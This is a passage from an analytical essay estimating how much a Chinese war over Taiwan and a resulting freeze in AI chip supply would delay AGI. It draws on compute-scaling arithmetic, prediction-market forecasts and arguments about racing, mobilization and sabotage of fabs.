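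The formula implies faster progress under a chip freeze than that conclusion suggests. If research compute stayed constant and labor doubled, progress would still speed up by about 46% (2^0.55), as long as ideas did not become harder to find. But if AI agents supplied the extra labor, they would need the same chips as experiments. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. With a fixed stock of chips, growth like that would soon leave fewer for experiments.

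Some algorithmic improvements also pay off only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% of compute in a small training run and 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. Gains measured while training runs were growing would overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks the bias is small because AI companies probably measure progress every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much. Ho and colleagues compare models over several years, so their sixfold figure could be more inflated, but they lacked the data to check.

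The evidence is inconclusive because no frontier developer has yet had to do research for years on a fixed stock of chips. For a freeze of a year or less, the full-pace case seems closer to the truth, since researchers would have a backlog of ideas and plenty of room to use their chips better. For a freeze of three years or more, the half-pace case is the safer guess, though progress could be faster if AI systems became good enough at research to find large improvements from small experiments.

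### What the worked example leaves out

**Moving chips to research.** Even if the world's supply of AI compute stopped growing, the leading developers could get more by taking over chips that others use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Taking over all the rest would roughly quadruple their supply, about one year's growth at OpenAI's recent pace. Spread over a three-year freeze, that would cut the one-year delay in the worked example to about six months. They would not get all of it, because Google, Meta and others want those chips for their own models and products.

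A developer could also move chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users toward smaller, cheaper ones. In a war, governments might order developers to put more chips into research. Without such an order, developers would have to weigh research against the revenue that pays for it.

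If 10% of the chip stock failed every year and nobody could replace the failed chips, three years of failures would add only about six weeks to the delay. Failures could cause a longer delay if they were concentrated in networking or cooling parts that whole data centers depend on.

The worked example assumes that compute returns to its old growth rate as soon as the freeze ends. If shipments instead restarted at their pre-crisis volume and grew from there, a three-year freeze would eventually leave the stock of compute four years behind its old path, adding about four months to the delay. Compute could also rebound faster than the example assumes, which would shorten the delay. Chip designers would have spent the crisis improving their designs, and builders could have finished data centers and power plants in time for the first deliveries. A rebound would make no difference if AGI arrived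 during the freeze.

**A financial crash** could delay the opening of new factories. Epoch AI argues that because the returns are so uncertain, investors expand AI compute in stages, seeing what each one earns before deciding on the next. If a crash scared them away at the start of a crisis, fewer factories would be built, which would mean fewer chips years later. Two extra years without growth in compute would add eight months to the delay in the full-pace case and 16 in the half-pace case. That alone could turn a modest delay into a substantial one, unless governments paid for the factories.

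### A calculation based on *AI 2027*

The LessWrong post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* adds the loss of Taiwan to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. In the scenario's faster ending, AI systems that speed up research about 150-fold arrive in November 2027, 30 months after the calculation's starting point in May 2025. A 150-fold speedup is a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI set.

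In the post's scenarios, an invasion destroys Taiwan's chip industry in March or November 2026 and cuts the flow of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18. In most versions, the US government responds by giving OpenBrain its rivals' chips, which immediately multiplies OpenBrain's compute by 2.5. China merges its developers' compute and steals an American model. Progress is proportional to the square root of compute in one version of the calculation and to compute itself in another.

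In the second version, the systems arrive after 33 to 41 months, or three to 11 months later than in the original scenario. The 41-month result mistakenly requires 3 × 10²⁹ operations, three times the target in the published code. OpenBrain would have needed about 39 months to perform that many operations even without an invasion, so a fair comparison gives a delay of about two months. With the code's target, the merged company would finish after about 25 months, earlier than in the original scenario, because the merger adds more compute than the invasion removes.

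The 33-month result leaves out the American merger and is more useful. In it, an invasion in November 2026, a year before the systems were due, delays them by three months, compared with six in the full-pace case above. The delay is shorter partly because the post counts the total operations a company has performed, and installed chips keep adding to that total at full speed. The post is mainly about whether the United States would keep enough of a lead to slow down for safety, so it doesn't test how the delay changes with the length of the shortage. Both of its invasion dates have now passed.

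## What do forecasters and advocates of an AI race expect?

The few forecasters who have addressed the question mostly expect a war over Taiwan to delay AGI, but hardly any have estimated by how much. Race advocates, who argue that the United States must reach advanced AI before China, focus more on whether Taiwan's vulnerability to attack is a reason to hurry. Some of their critics reply that hurrying could provoke an attack.

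### A 30% chance of derailment

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made the most explicit estimate in a 2023 paper, giving transformative AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. They defined it as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. This is much harder than doing most intellectual work, because it includes physical jobs and so requires cheap, capable robots.

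"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that must all go right, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies them to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. One of the ten is a 70% chance that no war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, derails AGI. Without that factor the estimate would still be under 0.6%, so the risk of war contributes little to the low estimate.

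The remaining 30% is the chance that a war happens and pushes AGI past 2043, not the chance of war alone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the online discussion. He read the 70% as the factor by which thinking about war should lower the odds of AGI by 2043, rather than as the probability of a separate event, and argued that a fair list would also include considerations that raise those odds.

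Another commenter doubted that TSMC mattered so much, since Samsung seemed to be about one generation behind it and Intel about two. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that AGI would still be feasible without TSMC but would take a handful of years longer. They thought that if AGI was otherwise likely to arrive in the last five or ten years before 2043, this delay had about an even chance of pushing it past 2043, and the commenter accepted that.

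Part of the argument in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" is now out of date. If AGI would otherwise arrive around 2030, a delay of several years would still put it well before 2043. The 2023 paper also said that nobody clearly had the algorithms for AGI, and gave a 60% chance that anyone would by 2043. Anthropic's models now lead about a quarter of the company's research and development. The paper also doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple for chipmaking capacity, but Nvidia probably could now.

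They were more accurate about a scenario in which AI chips had already used up the capacity of the alternatives to TSMC, leaving none to switch to. They set this in 2035, but it is already true of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

### What the forecasting sites say

In late October 2026, the estimated date for the first general AI system was November 2030 on Metaculus, a site where volunteers are scored on the accuracy of their predictions. The middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people had contributed, but anyone can join, so the number is little evidence of their expertise.

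Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, an archive of the question page, lists several conditions that one system must meet. These include passing a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, and controlling a robot that assembles a complicated model car. The robot requirement could make the forecast date later than it would be for AGI that only does intellectual work.

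The forecast date for AGI has moved a great deal without any war. In February 2026 it was April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. Over about eight months, forecasters moved it 29 months earlier, a shift larger than the two-year threshold for a substantial delay. If a war began, its effect on the forecast would be hard to separate from ordinary changes of mind.

Metaculus also lets users vote on factors that would change a forecast. In March 2026 a Chinese war with Taiwan had 84 votes, the most of any factor displayed, and was labeled as bringing AGI "Earlier". That label is probably backward, because the page also gave it to a collapse in AI funding and to limits on chip exports, while it labeled reliable AI agents "later". One user wrote that solving the alignment problem would shorten timelines, but that entry was also labeled "later". The archive did not introduce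 the error, because Metaculus's own page for an easier version of the question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), labels a Taiwan war the same way. If the labels are reversed, the votes support the view that a war would delay AGI, but they don't indicate by how long.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave an 18% chance of "yes" on *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* The market's creator wanted to know whether chip disruption or a boost from military research would have the larger effect, and planned to judge by the Metaculus date if war came first. Only 15 people had traded, using 627 units of play money in total, so one confident new trader could have changed the price considerably.

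Neither site appears to have a question about when AGI would arrive if China invaded Taiwan. Metaculus does have a question conditional on an invasion, but it is about Taiwan's stock index, which four forecasters expected to be 37% lower at the end of 2026 with an invasion than without one. The closest question about AI hardware is Manifold's *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030, what will FLOP/s per dollar*, which covers how much computing power a dollar would buy ten years after an invasion. Its five traders gave a 19% chance that a dollar would buy less than before the war.

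There are far more forecasts of the war itself. The main ones are Metaculus's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, which the user casens wrote in 2022, and Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*.

| Event | Chance | Date of estimate | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion before 2028 (Metaculus) | 10% | November 2025 | 886 |
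| Invasion before 2030 (Manifold) | 35% | April 2026 | about 1,000 |
| Full-scale blockade before 2030 (Metaculus) | 40% | November 2025 | 90 |
| Full-scale blockade before 2035 (Metaculus) | 70% | November 2025 | 90 |

These numbers are also unstable. In July 2025, the Metaculus forecast for an invasion before 2028 was 20%, twice the November figure. A similar question on Manifold was at about 22%, according to the LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*.

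The invasion forecasts also leave out some events that would stop chip production. As one trader on Manifold points out, an invasion counts only if at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel go to Taiwan to bring the main island under Beijing's rule. A blockade or a missile strike on TSMC wouldn't count, so the chance of losing Taiwan's chips could be well above the chance of an invasion.

### Wars that have nothing to do with AI

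The LessWrong post argues that AI forecasters usually leave out a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. In *AI 2027*, China considers attacking Taiwan only because the United States has pulled ahead in compute. In another scenario, China blockades the island as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, doesn't mention a conflict in its general forecasts. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* wants the scenario's compute forecast to allow for the United States losing its supply from Taiwan.

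A war could start for many reasons that don't involve AI. The post cites China's military buildup, its new landing barges and the age of its leader, Xi Jinping, who may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing wants the island regardless of any economic benefit, and wanted it long before large language models attracted attention.

The post's author thought this omission more serious when many forecasters expected AGI in the 2030s, and conceded that it mattered less to anyone confident of AGI before 2030. Since Metaculus forecasters have moved their date to 2030, there is less time for an unrelated war to come first. But there is still some, and the omission is easy to correct for roughly. If a forecast ignores war and there is a 30% chance of one that delays AGI by two years, the average date should move by

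0.3 × 24 months ≈ 7 months.

The effect on the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, depends on how uncertain the forecaster was. Let F(t) be the chance without a war that AGI arrives by time t, in years. Adding the war changes it to

G(t) = 0.7F(t) + 0.3F(t − 2),

and the new median is the time at which G reaches 50%. A forecaster who was certain of the date wouldn't move the median at all, because 70% of the probability would stay where it was. With a bell curve whose standard deviation is one year, the median moves by about six months. The Metaculus forecast is much wider and has a long tail of late dates. A curve fitted to it gives a shift of about eight months, slightly more than the average moves.

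The 30% has to be the chance that a war begins before AGI arrives, so it should be smaller for people who expect AGI soon. At 10%, the average forecast would move by less than three months. A war could still cause a long delay even if the risk of one changes the average only slightly. The seven-month figure, for example, averages a 70% chance of no delay and a 30% chance of a two-year delay.

### Does racing protect the chips or endanger them?

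Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a race in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AGI around 2027 and, about a year later, superintelligence that would provide a decisive military advantage. He wrote that the United States would be in "an all-out race with the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) if it was lucky, and "an all-out war" if it was unlucky. He also called for a government takeover of the leading AI labs. A review of his predictions, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

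On this view, the risk of losing Taiwan is a reason to build chips elsewhere and reach AGI before the supply stops. David Feith, a former technology official on the White House National Security Council, puts more emphasis on defending the island. He told a forum in Taipei that nobody could replace Taiwan's role in AI for the foreseeable future, and that the US and Taiwanese governments should strengthen deterrence to protect it (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). He also warned that problems such as factory permits could limit Taiwanese production in the United States.

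Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, thinks the AI race could make an attack on Taiwan's chip factories more attractive to China. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026), he responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion. If only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he says, China's best strategy would be "taking TSMC off of the board". He would therefore let China buy Nvidia's chips and let TSMC make Huawei's, but ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs.

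This is a good argument about incentives, but it works only if China accepts dependence on TSMC. The proposed Chinese ban on using foreign fabs for advanced chips would remove much of Beijing's stake in TSMC's survival. Selling chips to China would also help its AI developers in the meantime, which race advocates want to prevent.

Thompson's scenario depends on a decisive American lead. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) suggest in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Chinese fear of such a lead could be enough to prompt an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan's chips were long thought to deter an attack because China needed them too, but American export controls have weakened that protection by cutting China off from the best ones. If Chinese leaders came to believe the United States was close to a breakthrough, they might see an attack as a way to achieve unification and slow American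 AI at the same time.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Until then, an attack would do great damage to American AI, and less damage afterward. Successful reshoring would therefore make Taiwan safer from this kind of attack in the long run, but could give China a reason to act before the new fabs are ready.

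Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't claim that AI would be the main cause of a war. They expect politics to matter most, and they list reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about an army that has little combat experience. Chinese leaders may also regard talk of AGI as hype. Their labs were only a few months behind the American ones in 2025 despite a severe shortage of chips, so Beijing might not believe that it was losing irretrievably. (That small gap is poor evidence that chips don't matter, since a follower can learn from the leader's models.)

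An attack intended to stop AGI might also come too late. The full-pace case in the worked example suggests that if China waited until AGI looked a year away, even a three-year freeze on new chips would delay American developers by only about six months. To delay them much longer, China would also have to slow research or attack the data centers.

### Could mobilization make up for the lost chips?

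War has sometimes led governments to spend enormous sums on a technology, and the Manhattan Project is the usual comparison. Forecasters on Metaculus expect a government project of that kind for AGI around February 2028, but they give only an 11% chance that the first group to develop AGI will be part of a government project. Fewer than 100 people answered each question.

In the worked example, mobilization would cancel out a complete freeze only if it made algorithms improve more than 50% faster than usual without additional chips. More researchers and more help from AI might provide some of that speedup, but much of the talent and money would go to drones and other weapons. One Manifold trader expected a war to be too short for military spending to outweigh the chip losses.

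Even in peacetime, chip supply limited AI compute more than money did. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta reported more demand than they could serve, according to Stratechery, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in early 2026 that customers had named TSMC's chips as the bottleneck. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, but Wei expected this to add almost no output in 2026, a little in 2027 and a significant amount only in 2028 and 2029. A wartime government could offer TSMC's rivals far more money and still wait years for the chips, and it would have to build without much of the Taiwanese expertise that TSMC had.

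A government could move existing chips much faster. In the worked example, giving the leading developers everyone else's chips would add as much compute as about 17 months of normal growth. If a blockade stopped new chips for less time than that, mobilization could in principle bring AGI forward. This is the strongest case that war would speed up AI, but the government would have to seize nearly every AI chip in the world. Doubling the developers' compute is more realistic and would make up for about nine months without new chips.

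However, the more governments valued AI, the more reason they would have to attack each other's AI projects. The LessWrong post suggests that if leaders came to see AGI as decisive during a war, they might attack fabs and data centers, and that enough sabotage by both sides could significantly delay AGI. For example, China might use cyberattacks to disable fabs in the United States, and American forces might retaliate against Chinese fabs. Both countries would then depend on the chips they already had, which would favor the United States unless its data centers were also hit.

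It would be difficult to cause a long delay by destroying data centers. Under the worked example's assumptions, destroying half of the developers' chips would add about three months to the delay from a supply freeze, and destroying 90% would add about ten months. These figures assume that algorithms keep improving at their usual pace, which is unlikely if researchers have just lost 90% of their chips.
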